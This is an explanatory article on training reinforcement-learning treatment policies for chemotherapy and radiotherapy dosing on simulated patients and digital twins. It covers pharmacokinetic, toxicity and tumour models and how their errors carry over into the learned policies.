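# Digital Twins as Training Environments for Clinical Reinforcement Learning: How Model Error Reaches the Learned Policy

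## Training a treatment policy on simulated patients

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a type of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions, guided by a numerical reward. Medical researchers have applied it to chemotherapy, radiotherapy, insulin, sedation and the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that maps what a clinician knows about a patient to the next treatment decision. Because it cannot experiment on real patients, the program often trains on simulated ones. The simulator is usually a set of equations fitted to measurements from earlier patients. These equations are never exactly right, and their errors can make the learned policy wrong too.

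### Treatment as a sequence of decisions

Patients with lung cancer often receive paclitaxel in cycles, one dose every three weeks. The drug attacks the tumour but also depletes neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Oncologists grade this side effect, neutropenia, by the lowest count in each cycle, from 0 (no shortage) to 4 (life-threatening). Patients who stay at grade 0 tend to die sooner, which suggests that their dose was too low. The oncologist therefore wants the count to fall, but not too far, and has to choose each dose after seeing the effects of the previous ones.

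*Reinforcement learning and Bayesian data assimilation for model-informed precision dosing in oncology* (Maier, Hartung and colleagues, 2020) models six such cycles as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical form of an RL problem. The *state* at the start of each cycle consists of the patient's sex, age, neutrophil count before treatment and neutropenia grade in every cycle so far. The *action* is the dose. The *transition* is the step to the next state. It is probabilistic, so two patients with identical records can take the same dose and end the cycle at different grades, one at grade 2 and the other at grade 4. The *reward* is a number assigned to the new state, which Maier and colleagues set to +1 for grades 1 to 3, −1 for grade 0 and −2 for grade 4.

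"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. Neutropenia tends to get worse from cycle to cycle, so the latest grade alone would leave out relevant information, and the state also includes the earlier grades. Even this fuller state is a rough summary. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical observations as "partial measurements rather than the state itself". For example, a blood count on day 15 can miss the day on which the neutrophils were lowest.

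The rewards of the whole course add up to the return:

$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \gamma^3 R_4 + \gamma^4 R_5 + \gamma^5 R_6$$

Here $R_c$ is the reward after cycle $c$, and the *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of later cycles. If a patient has grade 4 in the first cycle and stays in the target range for the other five, the return with $\gamma = 1$ is 3 out of a possible 6. With $\gamma = 0.5$, a setting that Maier and colleagues use, it is about −1.03 out of a possible 1.97. Neither figure is the correct one, because the reward and the discount factor are judgements about what matters to the patient. In this example, the reward uses the neutrophil grade in place of any measure of the tumour itself.

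The *value* of a policy is the average return it collects. Standard paclitaxel dosing is already a crude policy, which gives 200 mg per square metre of body surface and 20% less after grade 4 neutropenia. RL searches for a policy with a higher value. Maier and colleagues' program repeatedly simulates courses of treatment and records the average return that followed each combination of state and dose. When a state comes up again, the program adds a bonus to the averages of doses it has seldom tried, then picks the dose with the highest total. After training, the researchers switch the bonus off, which leaves a large look-up table from states to doses.

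### Why the program cannot practise on patients

That bonus is meant to make the program explore, which on a real ward would mean giving people doses because hardly anyone had received them before. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, call the risk unjustifiable outside a formal trial. There are also far too many possible dosing sequences to try. Ribba (2023), in *Reinforcement learning as an innovative model-based approach*, gives the example of a machine that decides every five seconds whether to give a dose of the anaesthetic propofol. Over two minutes, there are more than 16 million possible sequences.

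Offline RL, the dominant approach in the medical literature, learns from existing records instead of by trial and error. The program searches the histories of past patients for decisions that seem to have led to better outcomes. But clinicians give more treatment to sicker patients, often for reasons that aren't recorded, so a helpful treatment can look harmful (confounding by indication). The records also don't show what another dose would have done. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, warns that a learned policy may recommend rare actions where the data support them least. Of 50 offline studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three tested the policy prospectively in humans and two tested it in a simulated environment. The other 45 relied on historical data for evaluation as well as training.

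Another option is to plan treatment at the bedside with a patient model. In the classical version, which Ribba describes, software first estimates the parameter values that best explain the patient's measurements, then simulates a range of feasible doses and picks the one with the best predicted result. Repeating this process after every new measurement is called model predictive control. *EHR-MPC* (2026) applies it to sepsis, using a patient model learned from intensive-care records. Such planning fits the individual well, but it needs computing and expert staff at the moment of treatment. Maier and colleagues had to simplify their bedside planner, which optimised only the next cycle's dose and ignored later cycles.

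Training in a simulator moves the computation to before treatment. The simulator takes a patient's state and a dose and returns the next state, so the program can explore freely without putting patients at risk, and the clinic receives a finished policy. Virtual patients are also easy to generate in large numbers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a simulator based on clinical data from 32 people to train a single policy on about a million virtual patients, with 512 new ones drawn for each of 2,000 updates.

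These approaches can be combined. Maier and colleagues also built a version that starts from the precomputed table and refines it after every cycle with the patient's own blood counts. In 1,000 virtual patients, the table alone produced less grade 0 and grade 4 neutropenia than standard dosing, and the refined version also reduced the variation between patients. Using a simulator doesn't remove the weaknesses of patient records, because its equations are fitted to data. If clinicians in those data gave sicker patients more of the drug, the bias can end up in the equations.

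### What goes into the simulator

Most simulators of drug treatment are built around two models. A pharmacokinetic (PK) model describes how the drug's concentration in the body rises after a dose and falls as the liver and kidneys remove it. A pharmacodynamic (PD) model describes how the drug's effect depends on that concentration.

The most useful single relation in pharmacokinetics is short. For a drug given into a vein, once repeated dosing has reached a steady state (as much drug leaves the body between doses as each dose adds),

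$$\text{exposure} = \frac{\text{dose}}{\text{clearance}}$$

Exposure is the area under the curve of concentration against time over one dosing interval. Clearance measures the body's ability to eliminate the drug, in units of volume per time. For a drug taken by mouth, the dose has to be multiplied by the fraction that reaches the bloodstream intact (Benet and Sodhi, 2025, *Simplifying Pharmacokinetics, Applying it to Drug and Dosage Form Development*). A patient who clears the drug half as fast gets twice the exposure from the same dose, and nobody can tell by looking at the patient. This inverse relation between clearance and exposure assumes that elimination speeds up in proportion to concentration. That holds for most drugs, though StatPearls, an online medical reference, lists alcohol and phenytoin as exceptions.

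A toxicity model relates exposure to harm. In radiotherapy, it might give the probability of organ damage at a given absorbed dose. For paclitaxel, the harm is the fall in neutrophils, so the PD model also serves as the toxicity model. Some simulators follow several effects at once. In *Precision Dosing in Presence of Multiobjective Therapies*, De Carlo, Tosca and Magni (2025) trained a policy for the blood-cancer drug givinostat on a PK-PD model of platelets, white cells and the share of red cells in the blood.

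A virtual patient is one complete set of parameter values, including clearance, starting neutrophil count and the speed at which new cells mature. The values can be drawn at random from the fitted population, in which case the virtual patient represents no particular person, or they can come from a real person's measurements and represent that person.

### Surrogate models and digital twins

A surrogate model is a fitted model that stands in for either the real patient or a larger model that is too slow to train on. *Toward Actionable Digital Twins for Radiation-Based Imaging and Therapy* (Soykan, 2026) develops a surrogate for radiotherapy dose. Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* that the work of building and checking a complex surrogate can outweigh the simulation time it saves. A surrogate of a simulator also adds its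 own errors to the simulator's.

A digital twin is, at minimum, a simulator fitted to one patient. The 2024 definition from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also requires that a twin be "dynamically updated with data from its physical twin", be able to predict, and inform decisions. *A scoping review of human digital twins in healthcare applications* (Tudor, Shargo and colleagues, 2025) examined 149 studies that claimed to create or evaluate a digital twin and found that only 18 met the full definition. In another 87, the researchers fitted a model to a patient but never updated it. Of the 11 cancer models, only one met the definition, and five were cohorts of virtual patients.

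RL papers also commonly use "digital twin" in the looser sense. In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (2025), a study of how to take patients off heart pumps, the twin is a neural network trained on historical data to predict the next physiological state. The twin in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support* (Qin, Yu and Wang, 2025) does correct its model of the patient during treatment, although the experiments ran in a synthetic simulator. Such updating may correct errors from a bad initial fit, which would persist in a simulator fitted only once.

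### From patient data to the patient

Xie and colleagues' work on prostate cancer covers every step from data to policy. The treatment is adaptive therapy, in which clinicians pause the drug abiraterone once the tumour has shrunk, instead of giving it continuously, so that drug-sensitive cells survive and compete with the resistant ones. The policy determines each month whether to treat.

The data are blood tests for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a marker of tumour burden, from 17 patients in a pilot trial and 15 on continuous treatment. These tests are already an imperfect measure of the tumour. Two successive PSA readings have to differ by about 19% before anyone can tell the change from noise, and a cancer can progress on scans with no rise in PSA.

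The fitted model has two equations, one for the number of sensitive cells and one for the number of resistant cells. Because it was fitted to only 32 patients, its parameter estimates are uncertain. The fit also gives every patient the same growth factor and the same strength of competition between the cell types, and lets only the starting cell numbers differ. The model fitted three patients poorly, which suggests that the shared values do not suit everyone. The equations may also have the wrong form, in which case no choice of parameters would make them accurate.

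To turn a model into a simulator, Xie and colleagues had to create a patient population and a scoring rule. They made virtual patients by multiplying the fitted starting cell numbers by random factors, and real patients may fall outside the resulting range. They defined progression as a tumour burden 20% above its starting level and gave one point for each month without it. This definition mattered a great deal, because under an alternative that counts growth as progression only while the patient is on the drug, the trained policies scored no better than a rule that withholds treatment whenever allowed.

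Training can stop before it finds the best policy for the simulator. More computing may fix this optimisation failure, but it does not correct model error, because a more thorough search only fits the policy more closely to an inaccurate model of the patient. In the worst case, the policy scores well because the simulator's errors make its treatment choices look better than they are.

Applying the policy to real patients introduces further errors. A new policy can take patients into states that the original data may hardly cover. Zhao points out that a model can be accurate for patients under the old treatment and unreliable for the same patients under the new one. Small errors in one month's prediction also feed into the next month's. Simulators also leave out some of what happens in a hospital. The paclitaxel simulations of Maier and colleagues ignored drop-outs, other medicines and dose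 cuts for other side effects, and they produced a different rate of grade 4 neutropenia from the clinical trial they were modelled on.

In the simulator, virtual patients treated under the prostate policy go 50 months on average before progression, compared with 30 under the pause-and-resume rule of the pilot trial and 16 under continuous treatment. According to Xie and colleagues, earlier RL policies for this disease had been tested only on the models used to train them. More recently, *Adaptive Chemotherapy Control under Tumor Heterogeneity via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies policies learned on one nominal patient to 100 virtual patients with different parameters but the same equations. Varying the parameters is a sensible check because they are often prohibitively difficult to confirm for any particular patient, as Eastman, Przedborski and Kohandel (2021) note in *Reinforcement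 learning derived chemotherapeutic schedules for robust patient-specific therapy*.

Xie and colleagues also added random errors of up to about 20% to the PSA readings while leaving their tumour equations unchanged, and the 50 months fell to 33. Real patients will differ from the simulator in more ways than that, and nobody will have chosen or measured most of the differences. We therefore need to know when a policy that is good in the simulator remains good in the patient.

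## Building the simulator from fitted drug and toxicity models

A simulator for drug dosing usually starts as a pharmacometric model, a set of equations that pharmacologists use to analyse clinical trials. Researchers choose the equations, fit them to a group of patients and work out how to adjust them to one person. They then add the allowed doses, decision schedule and reward that RL needs. Diabetes researchers can skip much of this work because they share an existing simulator, UVA/Padova, but almost every cancer drug needs its own simulator.

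### Choosing the equations

The simplest PK model treats the body as one well-mixed tank, called a compartment. For a drug given into a vein, the amount in the tank, $A$, changes as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \text{input}(t) - \frac{CL}{V}\,A, \qquad C = \frac{A}{V}$$

Here $C$ is the concentration, $CL$ is the clearance and $V$ is the volume of distribution, the volume of fluid that would give the measured concentration if the drug were spread evenly through it. After a single rapid injection of a dose $D$, the solution is

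$$C(t) = \frac{D}{V}\,e^{-(CL/V)\,t}$$

Suppose a patient is injected with 100 mg of a drug that has a volume of distribution of 50 litres and a clearance of 5 litres per hour. The concentration starts at 2 mg/L and halves about every 7 hours, and the exposure is 100/5 = 20 mg·h/L. In a patient who clears the drug half as fast, the concentration starts at the same level but halves about every 14 hours, so the exposure doubles to 40 mg·h/L. Blood samples taken right after the injection would show the same concentration in both patients, but samples taken the next morning would show the difference. Models of drugs taken as tablets need an extra compartment for the gut. Models of many drugs, including paclitaxel, also need compartments for tissues that take up the drug and release it slowly.

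The effect on the blood takes longer. Neutrophils need several days to mature in the bone marrow, so the count keeps falling after most of the drug has gone. The standard model of this delay, which Lena Friberg and colleagues published in 2002, passes the cells along a chain of compartments:

$$\begin{aligned}
\frac{dP}{dt} &= k_{tr}\,P\,(1-E)\left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{\phi} - k_{tr}\,P\\
\frac{dT_1}{dt} &= k_{tr}\,(P-T_1)\\
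\frac{dT_2}{dt} &= k_{tr}\,(T_1-T_2)\\
\frac{dT_3}{dt} &= k_{tr}\,(T_2-T_3)\\
\frac{dN}{dt} &= k_{tr}\,(T_3-N)
\end{aligned}$$

$P$ is the pool of dividing cells in the marrow, $T_1$ to $T_3$ are stages of maturation, and $N$ is the neutrophil count in the blood, with $N_0$ its value before treatment. The drug acts only in the top equation, where $E$ is the fraction by which it cuts the production of new cells. Often $E$ is proportional to the drug concentration $C$, so $E = sC$, where $s$ is the patient's sensitivity to the drug. In this common version of the model, cells leave every compartment at the same rate $k_{tr}$, so they take $4/k_{tr}$ on average to get from the dividing pool to the blood. If that is five days, about 3% of the cells in each stage move on every hour.

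Without the drug, and with $N = N_0$, gains and losses cancel in every equation and the count stays constant. A dose shrinks $P$ within hours, but $T_3$ is still full of cells that formed earlier, so $N$ barely changes at first. The count reaches its lowest point once the shortage of new cells has passed down the chain. The term $(N_0/N)^{\phi}$ represents how the body speeds up production when neutrophils run low. With $\phi = 0.2$, a count at half its normal level raises production by 15%.

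This chain always returns toward the same $N_0$, so if the marrow has recovered by the next dose, an equal dose produces an equal fall in neutrophils. But neutropenia on paclitaxel tends to deepen from cycle to cycle, so Maier and colleagues trained their policy on a model of cumulative neutropenia. A policy trained on the standard chain, however long, would have little to gain from holding back an early dose to protect later cycles.

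Some simulators are built without patient data. *Machine Learning Methods for Precision Dosing in Anticancer Drug Therapy* (Teplytska, Ernst and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 17 studies, 12 of which used RL, many of them on simulated patients. Several of these used a general model of immune cells, normal cells, tumour cells and drug concentration, with different parameter values for a young adult, a pregnant woman and an elderly person. Eastman and colleagues based their chemotherapy schedules on a model of breast and ovarian cancer in mice, which Teplytska and colleagues note nobody had validated in humans. Such models are fine for comparing algorithms but give little reason to trust a particular dose.

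### Fitting a population

A trial participant may give only a handful of blood samples, too few to pin down every parameter. Pharmacologists therefore fit all the participants together in a population model, also called a nonlinear mixed-effects model. It has typical values for the parameters, a spread between patients, and a residual error for whatever is left over. For clearance, the usual form is

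$$CL_i = CL_{TV}\,e^{\eta_i}, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\omega^2)$$

where $CL_{TV}$ is the typical value and $\eta_i$ is patient $i$'s departure from it. If the typical clearance is 5 litres per hour and $\omega$ is 0.3, about 95% of patients fall between 2.8 and 9. The typical value can itself depend on covariates, which are known characteristics such as age, sex or kidney function. This reduces the spread that remains unexplained.

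Each measurement $y_{ij}$ is then the model's prediction for that patient at that time plus a residual error:

$$y_{ij} = h(t_{ij};\theta_i) + \varepsilon_{ij}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\Sigma)$$

Here $\theta_i$ stands for all of the patient's parameters. The residual covers laboratory error, samples taken at the wrong time and, as Maier and colleagues point out, misspecification. If the equations have the wrong form, much of the mismatch ends up in $\Sigma$, where it looks like noise.

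To fit the model, software searches for the typical values, the between-patient spread $\Omega$ (which contains $\omega^2$ for each parameter) and the residual variance that make the observed data most probable:

$$L = \prod_i \int p(y_i \mid \theta, \Sigma)\; p(\theta \mid \theta_{TV}(\text{cov}_i), \Omega)\; d\theta$$

Because nobody knows a patient's true parameters, the integral averages the probability of that patient's data over all the parameter values plausible in the population. A patient with ten samples influences the fit more than a patient with two, though both contribute.

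To make virtual patients, the researcher reverses this process by drawing covariates, drawing parameters around the typical values for those covariates, and running the equations. A plain random draw produces mostly average patients, so De Carlo and colleagues used stratified sampling in their givinostat study to get 98 virtual patients with a wide range of starting conditions and responses. Stratified sampling helps expose a policy to unusual patients, but it can't produce kinds of patient that the fitted distribution leaves out. For example, the prostate cancer simulator uses a shared growth factor, so sampling can't produce a fast-growing tumour in one person and a slow-growing one in another.

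### Estimating one patient's parameters

The population model also provides a starting guess for a new patient. Before any measurements, the best description of that person is the fitted distribution for people with the same covariates. Each treatment cycle then brings new data, and Bayes' rule updates the guess:

$$p(\theta \mid y_{1:c}) \;\propto\; p(y_c \mid \theta)\; p(\theta \mid y_{1:c-1})$$

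The right-hand side contains the probability of the latest measurements under each candidate set of parameters and the distribution left over from the previous cycle. Suppose the drug with a typical clearance of 5 litres per hour is given to a patient whose measured exposure implies a clearance of 2.5. If the measurement error is as large as the spread between patients, the most probable clearance is about 3.5, halfway between the two on a logarithmic scale. Two more measurements that agree with the first would lower it to about 3.

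This caution protects against overreacting to one bad sample, but it makes early estimates least accurate for patients who really are unusual, and they are the ones who most need an individual dose. If this patient's true clearance is 2.5, a dose chosen after one measurement to give an exposure of 20 would give about 28.

Software can summarise the updated distribution in different ways. The simplest is to keep only the most probable parameter values, known as the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Maier and colleagues instead kept a large set of candidate patients, which they call particles, and after each cycle gave more weight to those that had predicted the blood counts well. The difference matters because the danger lies in the less probable values. The MAP estimate might predict grade 3 neutropenia for a given dose while a fifth of the weight sits on particles that predict grade 4.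 With particles, the software can choose the dose that minimises a weighted risk, in this case

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\,P(\text{grade }0) + \tfrac{2}{3}\,P(\text{grade }4)$$

Their 2020 paclitaxel study was an early comparison of these options with RL. It tested standard dosing, a published dosing table based on measured drug exposure, MAP-guided dosing, particle-guided dosing, an RL look-up table and a version of the RL table refined using particles. The simulated blood counts came from days 0 and 15 of each cycle. The exposure table prevented some of the deepest falls in neutrophils but left more patients at grade 0, whereas the RL table reduced both problems. Grade 4 neutropenia became more common over the cycles under MAP-guided dosing, even though the software received the patients' data throughout, but less common under particle-guided dosing.

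Particles alone did about as well as particles with RL, although the particle-only method planned just one cycle ahead. In this example, modeling the individual patient well seems to have mattered more than long-range planning. The comparison isn't exact, because the two methods weighted grades 0 and 4 slightly differently. Maier and colleagues expect RL to matter more when effects are slower or several outcomes must be balanced.

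In the RL table, the first-cycle dose depended mainly on the patient's neutrophil count before treatment, and age and sex made little difference. In the published exposure table, the first dose depends only on age and sex. Whether the RL result holds for paclitaxel outside the simulator depends on the model's accuracy, because the starting count is one of the parameters that govern the simulated fall in neutrophils.

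The blood counts in this comparison came from the same equations that the software used to interpret them. Bayesian updating tends to find the right parameters in that case. If the equations are wrong, it finds the parameters that make them best fit the data, and more data reduces the estimated uncertainty around those parameters.

### Adding decisions and a reward

De Carlo and colleagues built their givinostat environment for polycythemia vera, a blood cancer in which the marrow makes too many cells. Treatment should bring platelets to 150–400 billion per litre, white cells to 4–10 billion per litre, and the share of red cells in the blood to below 45%. A patient who meets all these targets has a complete response. Givinostat can also push platelets and white cells too low, so these counts measure both benefit and harm.

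The researchers took most of the decision rules from the protocol of a planned phase III trial. There are seven daily doses, from 50 to 200 mg in steps of 25. Dose decisions are made every 28 days, and each can change the dose by only one step. Severe toxicity (platelets below 75 billion per litre or white cells below 3 billion) stops treatment for 14 days. The trial protocol starts everyone on 100 mg, whereas the policy could start at any dose. It could also change the dose of a patient who was doing well, which the protocol does not allow.

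The policy's input is a category for each blood count (four for platelets, four for white cells, two for red cells) and a code for the last dose and any interruption, with 15 possible values during treatment. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 × 15 = 480 states, and seven more describe patients before their first dose. The policy cannot distinguish a platelet count of 155 from one of 395, although the first is close to a shortage.

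The reward for each cycle scores every blood measure on its level at the end of the cycle (weight 10), the share of days in range (weight 7) and whether it is stable or moving in the right direction (weight 5). At first, any severe toxicity set the whole reward to zero. Under that rule, the policy trained for the whole population chose low doses, and too few patients reached a complete response. De Carlo and colleagues then softened the penalty without changing the simulated patients, and the response rate rose.

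To train the policy they used Q-learning, which fills in a table of $Q(s,a)$, the estimated return from giving dose $a$ in state $s$. After each simulated cycle, the program adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \lambda\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The part in brackets compares the old estimate with the reward just received, $r$, plus the best estimate available from the next state, $s'$. The learning rate $\lambda$ sets how much the entry changes. Over many simulated courses, the estimates for early doses come to reflect the late toxicity those doses caused.

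### One policy for everyone or one for each patient

De Carlo and colleagues trained one population policy on all 98 virtual patients and 98 individual policies, each on one patient's model. On ten fresh sets of 98 virtual patients, the population policy produced a complete response after eight months in 77% of patients, compared with 83% under the trial protocol. About 40% of patients on the population policy had at least one episode of severe toxicity, compared with 14% under the protocol. The policy tended to start at 150 or 200 mg, so most of its severe toxicity episodes occurred early in treatment.

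The individual policies did far better. The table shows all the strategies on the 98 patients used for training.

| | Trial protocol | Population policy | Individual policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete response at 8 months | 79% | 75% | 93% |
| Median days to a stable response | 105 | 99 | 47 |
| Patients with severe toxicity | 12% | 44% | 0% |

Part of the gap in toxicity arises because the individual policies trained with the original reward, which drops to zero after severe toxicity, while the population policy trained with the softened one. The more important reason is that the individual policies had information that no clinic would have. De Carlo and colleagues assumed that the PK-PD model describes each patient perfectly, that all of the patient's parameters are known before the first dose, and that there is no residual variability. A virtual patient therefore responds the same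 way every time to the same doses, so the program could in effect train on the same course of treatment on which it would later be scored.

The researchers attribute much of the improvement to the first dose. The individual policies often started with the highest or lowest dose, or gave a large first dose to a patient who could tolerate it, and then made a median of one adjustment. But a doctor has no data on how a patient responds to the drug before the first dose, so the 93% is best read as a ceiling, the result possible with perfect knowledge of a perfect model. When the researchers added a bonus for being in complete response at month eight, when the planned trial would measure it, every virtual patient was in complete response at that point.

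An earlier study by the same group, reviewed by Teplytska and colleagues, developed individual policies for dosing erdafitinib, a drug for cancer of the urinary tract, to keep blood phosphate within a target range in 141 virtual patients. After four months, 98% of complete responders were on target, compared with 70% under the dosing rules approved in the US. Among partial responders, the figures at the end of treatment were 68% and 57%. This study also assumed that the fitted model matched the patient exactly.

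Training the 98 individual givinostat policies took 26 days on a machine with eight processor cores, and training the population policy took 52 days. De Carlo and colleagues attribute the slow training largely to their software, which used one program to make dosing decisions and another, NONMEM, to simulate the patients. Speed matters clinically when the parameters have to be learned during treatment, because every new blood test changes the patient's model and the policy needs retraining before the next dose is due.

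*Model-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Precision Dosing of Carboplatin* (Gaiffi, Tosca and Magni, 2026) uses that more realistic arrangement. Carboplatin, a chemotherapy drug for lung cancer, lowers platelet and neutrophil counts. The aim was to give as much of it as possible without severe toxicity. For each 21-day cycle, a policy chose either no drug or one of seven multiples of the patient's standard dose, from 0.5 to 1.5. The state consisted of the worst toxicity grade and the previous dose.

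The study compared a population policy trained on 120 virtual patients, individual policies trained on each patient's true parameters, and a Bayesian version. In the Bayesian version, the population policy picks the first dose. The software then estimates the patient's parameters from the simulated measurements, trains a new policy on them for the next dose, and repeats this every cycle. It estimates the parameters with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many plausible parameter sets instead of settling on one. The draws from each cycle supply the starting distribution for the next.

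In 41 test patients over five cycles, the population policy led to 286 episodes of grade 4 toxicity at an average dose of 576.3 mg. The individual policies led to 98 episodes at 560.2 mg. That is about two-thirds fewer severe episodes with an average dose only 3% lower, but better distributed among patients and cycles. The Bayesian version fell in between, though Gaiffi and colleagues give no figures for it in their abstract. On their poster, they call the individual policies an "unreachable benchmark".

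Forty-one patients and five cycles make 205 cycles, fewer than the 286 episodes, so a single cycle must be able to count more than once, presumably for platelets and neutrophils separately. The 98 severe episodes are still a lot for policies that had full information about their patients. Either the virtual patients were very sensitive to the drug or the reward weighted dose heavily. The Bayesian result is the most relevant to practice because it doesn't assume that the parameters are known, though it still assumes that the equations are right.

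### Radiation dose and the risk of complications

In radiotherapy the simulator starts from the absorbed dose, measured in grays (Gy), instead of a drug concentration. The usual equation for the fraction of cells that survive a single dose $D$ is the linear-quadratic model:

$$S(D) = e^{-\alpha D - \beta D^2}$$

Because of the squared term, one large dose kills more cells than the same total in smaller doses. *Optimal Fractionation Scheduling for Radiotherapy Treatments with Reinforcement Learning, Tumor Growth Modeling* (Ghislain, Martin and colleagues, 2025) sets $\alpha$ to 0.315 and $\beta$ to 0.0662 for rectal cancer. Without the paper's correction for oxygen, about 10% of tumour cells survive one dose of 4 Gy, and 17% survive two doses of 2 Gy. Healthy cell survival also rises with the smaller doses, from 68% to 75%. Conventional schedules therefore split the treatment into about 30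 sessions, called fractions, of around 2 Gy each.

Cell survival doesn't directly give the chance that a patient will suffer a complication. For that, many researchers use the Lyman model of normal-tissue complication probability (NTCP). An organ rarely receives an even dose, so the calculation first converts the uneven dose into a single number, the generalised equivalent uniform dose:

$$\text{gEUD} = \Big(\sum_i v_i\, D_i^{1/n}\Big)^{n}$$

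where $v_i$ is the fraction of the organ that receives dose $D_i$. The probability of a complication is then

$$\text{NTCP} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \int_{-\infty}^{\tau} e^{-x^2/2}\,dx, \qquad \tau = \frac{\text{gEUD} - TD_{50}}{m \cdot TD_{50}}$$

$TD_{50}$ is the uniform dose that would cause the complication in half of patients, and $m$ sets how gradually the risk rises around it. The parameter $n$ sets how uneven doses across the organ affect the predicted risk. The risk depends only on the average dose when $n = 1$ and, in the limit as $n$ approaches 0, only on the highest dose.

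The choice of $n$ can affect the predicted risk more than anything else. Suppose half of a lung receives 40 Gy and the other half receives nothing. Ghislain and colleagues use $TD_{50}$ = 29.88 Gy and $m$ = 0.4 for symptomatic lung inflammation. With these values and $n = 1$, the equivalent dose is 20 Gy and the risk is 20%. With their value of $n = 0.15$, the equivalent dose is 36 Gy and the risk is 70%. They deliberately chose $n$ well below the published values, and in one place they describe the result as a lower bound on the risk. The formula instead gives an upper bound, because lowering $n$ can only raise the equivalent dose.

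Their simulator is an agent-based model, in which every cell is a separate object that follows rules for absorbing nutrients, dividing and dying. The cells live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares with varying levels of glucose and oxygen. A single cancer cell multiplies until there are 9,000, and then treatment begins. Once a day, the policy sees the numbers of healthy and cancer cells and chooses a dose of 1, 2, 3 or 4 Gy. The reward is

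$$r = -\frac{d}{400} + \frac{c - 5h}{100{,}000}$$

for a dose $d$ that kills $c$ cancer cells and $h$ healthy ones. A course succeeds only if no cancer cell survives. The program learns by SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning that updates each estimate with the action the policy actually takes next instead of the best one available.

The table gives averages over 100 simulated courses.

| Site and complication | Conventional schedule | NTCP | RL policy | NTCP |
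|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectum, bleeding | 51.0 Gy in 28 fractions | 10.7% | 25.6 Gy in 8 fractions | 0.006% |
| Head and neck, dry mouth | 59.4 Gy in 30 fractions | 80.4% | 34.0 Gy in 10 fractions | 31.3% |
| Lung, symptomatic inflammation | 57.0 Gy in 29 fractions | 99.4% | 35.0 Gy in 11 fractions | 61.9% |

Ghislain and colleagues summarise these results as reductions in healthy tissue damage of 10.7%, 49.1% and 37.5%. These are percentage-point differences between complication probabilities. In relative terms, the simulated risk falls almost to zero for the rectum, by 61% for the head and neck, and by 38% for the lung.

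I would not apply any of these numbers to patients. The toxicity model predicts that conventional radiotherapy causes symptomatic lung inflammation in 99% of people with lung cancer. The real rate is far lower, so the model is badly wrong even before the policy acts. Besides using a low value of $n$, the model also treats every grid square outside the target area as the "organ", so the organ contains only tissue close to the tumour.

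The Lyman calculation, as published, also uses the total dose without correcting for fraction size. A dose of 35 Gy damages healthy tissue more in 3 Gy fractions than in 2 Gy fractions. With $\alpha/\beta = 3$, the ratio that Ghislain and colleagues cite for normal tissue, the standard conversion makes the lung policy's 35 Gy equivalent to about 43 Gy in 2 Gy fractions. That is still well below 57 Gy, so the policy's advantage would shrink but probably not disappear. In the policy's favour, the researchers calculated the complication probability afterwards rather than including it in the reward, so the policy could not adapt to the quirks of the Lyman model.

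The policy may manage with so little radiation partly because of its schedule and partly because the simulated tumour is easy to treat. It starts with a dose of 4 Gy, which kills 82% of the cancer cells and 12% of the healthy ones, stays above 3 Gy for the first half of the course, and then lowers the dose. The simulated radiation always hits the tumour precisely, and the researchers chose the tumour's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ so that conventional schedules would eradicate it. They concede that their models "offer solutions with relative ease".

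They also tested the trained policies on tumours with other values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. With $\alpha$ lowered from 0.325 to 0.25 for the lung, the policy still eradicated every tumour, but the complication probability rose from 62% to 98%. For the most resistant rectal tumour, with $\alpha$ at 0.065, the policy never eradicated the cancer, because the cells multiplied faster than the maximum daily dose of 4 Gy could kill them. Retraining on that tumour didn't help, since the policy still couldn't choose a higher dose.

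The grid and the reward came from *Reinforcement Learning for Radiotherapy Dose Fractioning Automation* (Moreau, François-Lavet and colleagues, 2021), whose policies also started with large doses and then reduced them. Earlier work on lung radiotherapy used machine learning to build the toxicity model itself. Using records of 114 lung cancer patients, Tseng and colleagues (2017) trained one neural network to generate synthetic patients and another to predict how a patient's condition would change with the dose. They then trained a policy on those predictions to control the tumour without causing lung inflammation. A neural network isn't limited to the shape of the Lyman curve, but 114 patients is a small sample from which to learn a shape, and synthetic patients add no new information about the effects of radiation. *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* (2026) lists more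 recent work on reducing doses for head and neck cancer, and names reliable simulators as one of the conditions for clinical use.

### Reducing a large model to a small one

A grid of 50 by 50 squares is small enough to train on directly, but researchers would like digital twins to be much more detailed. A twin of a patient with pneumonia, for example, might combine an agent-based model of lung tissue with a network of signals inside each cell and equations for how substances diffuse between cells. Such a model can be too slow to run the many thousands of times needed to search for the best treatment. Standard optimisation methods also need equations, which a set of rules for individual cells doesn't provide.

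One answer is a surrogate, which here means a small model that stands in for the large model rather than for the patient. In *Surrogate modeling and control of medical digital twins*, Fonseca, Böttcher and colleagues (2024) run the large model many times, average out its randomness, and fit a few differential equations to the totals, such as the number of cells of each type. They then find the best intervention for those equations and apply it to the large model.

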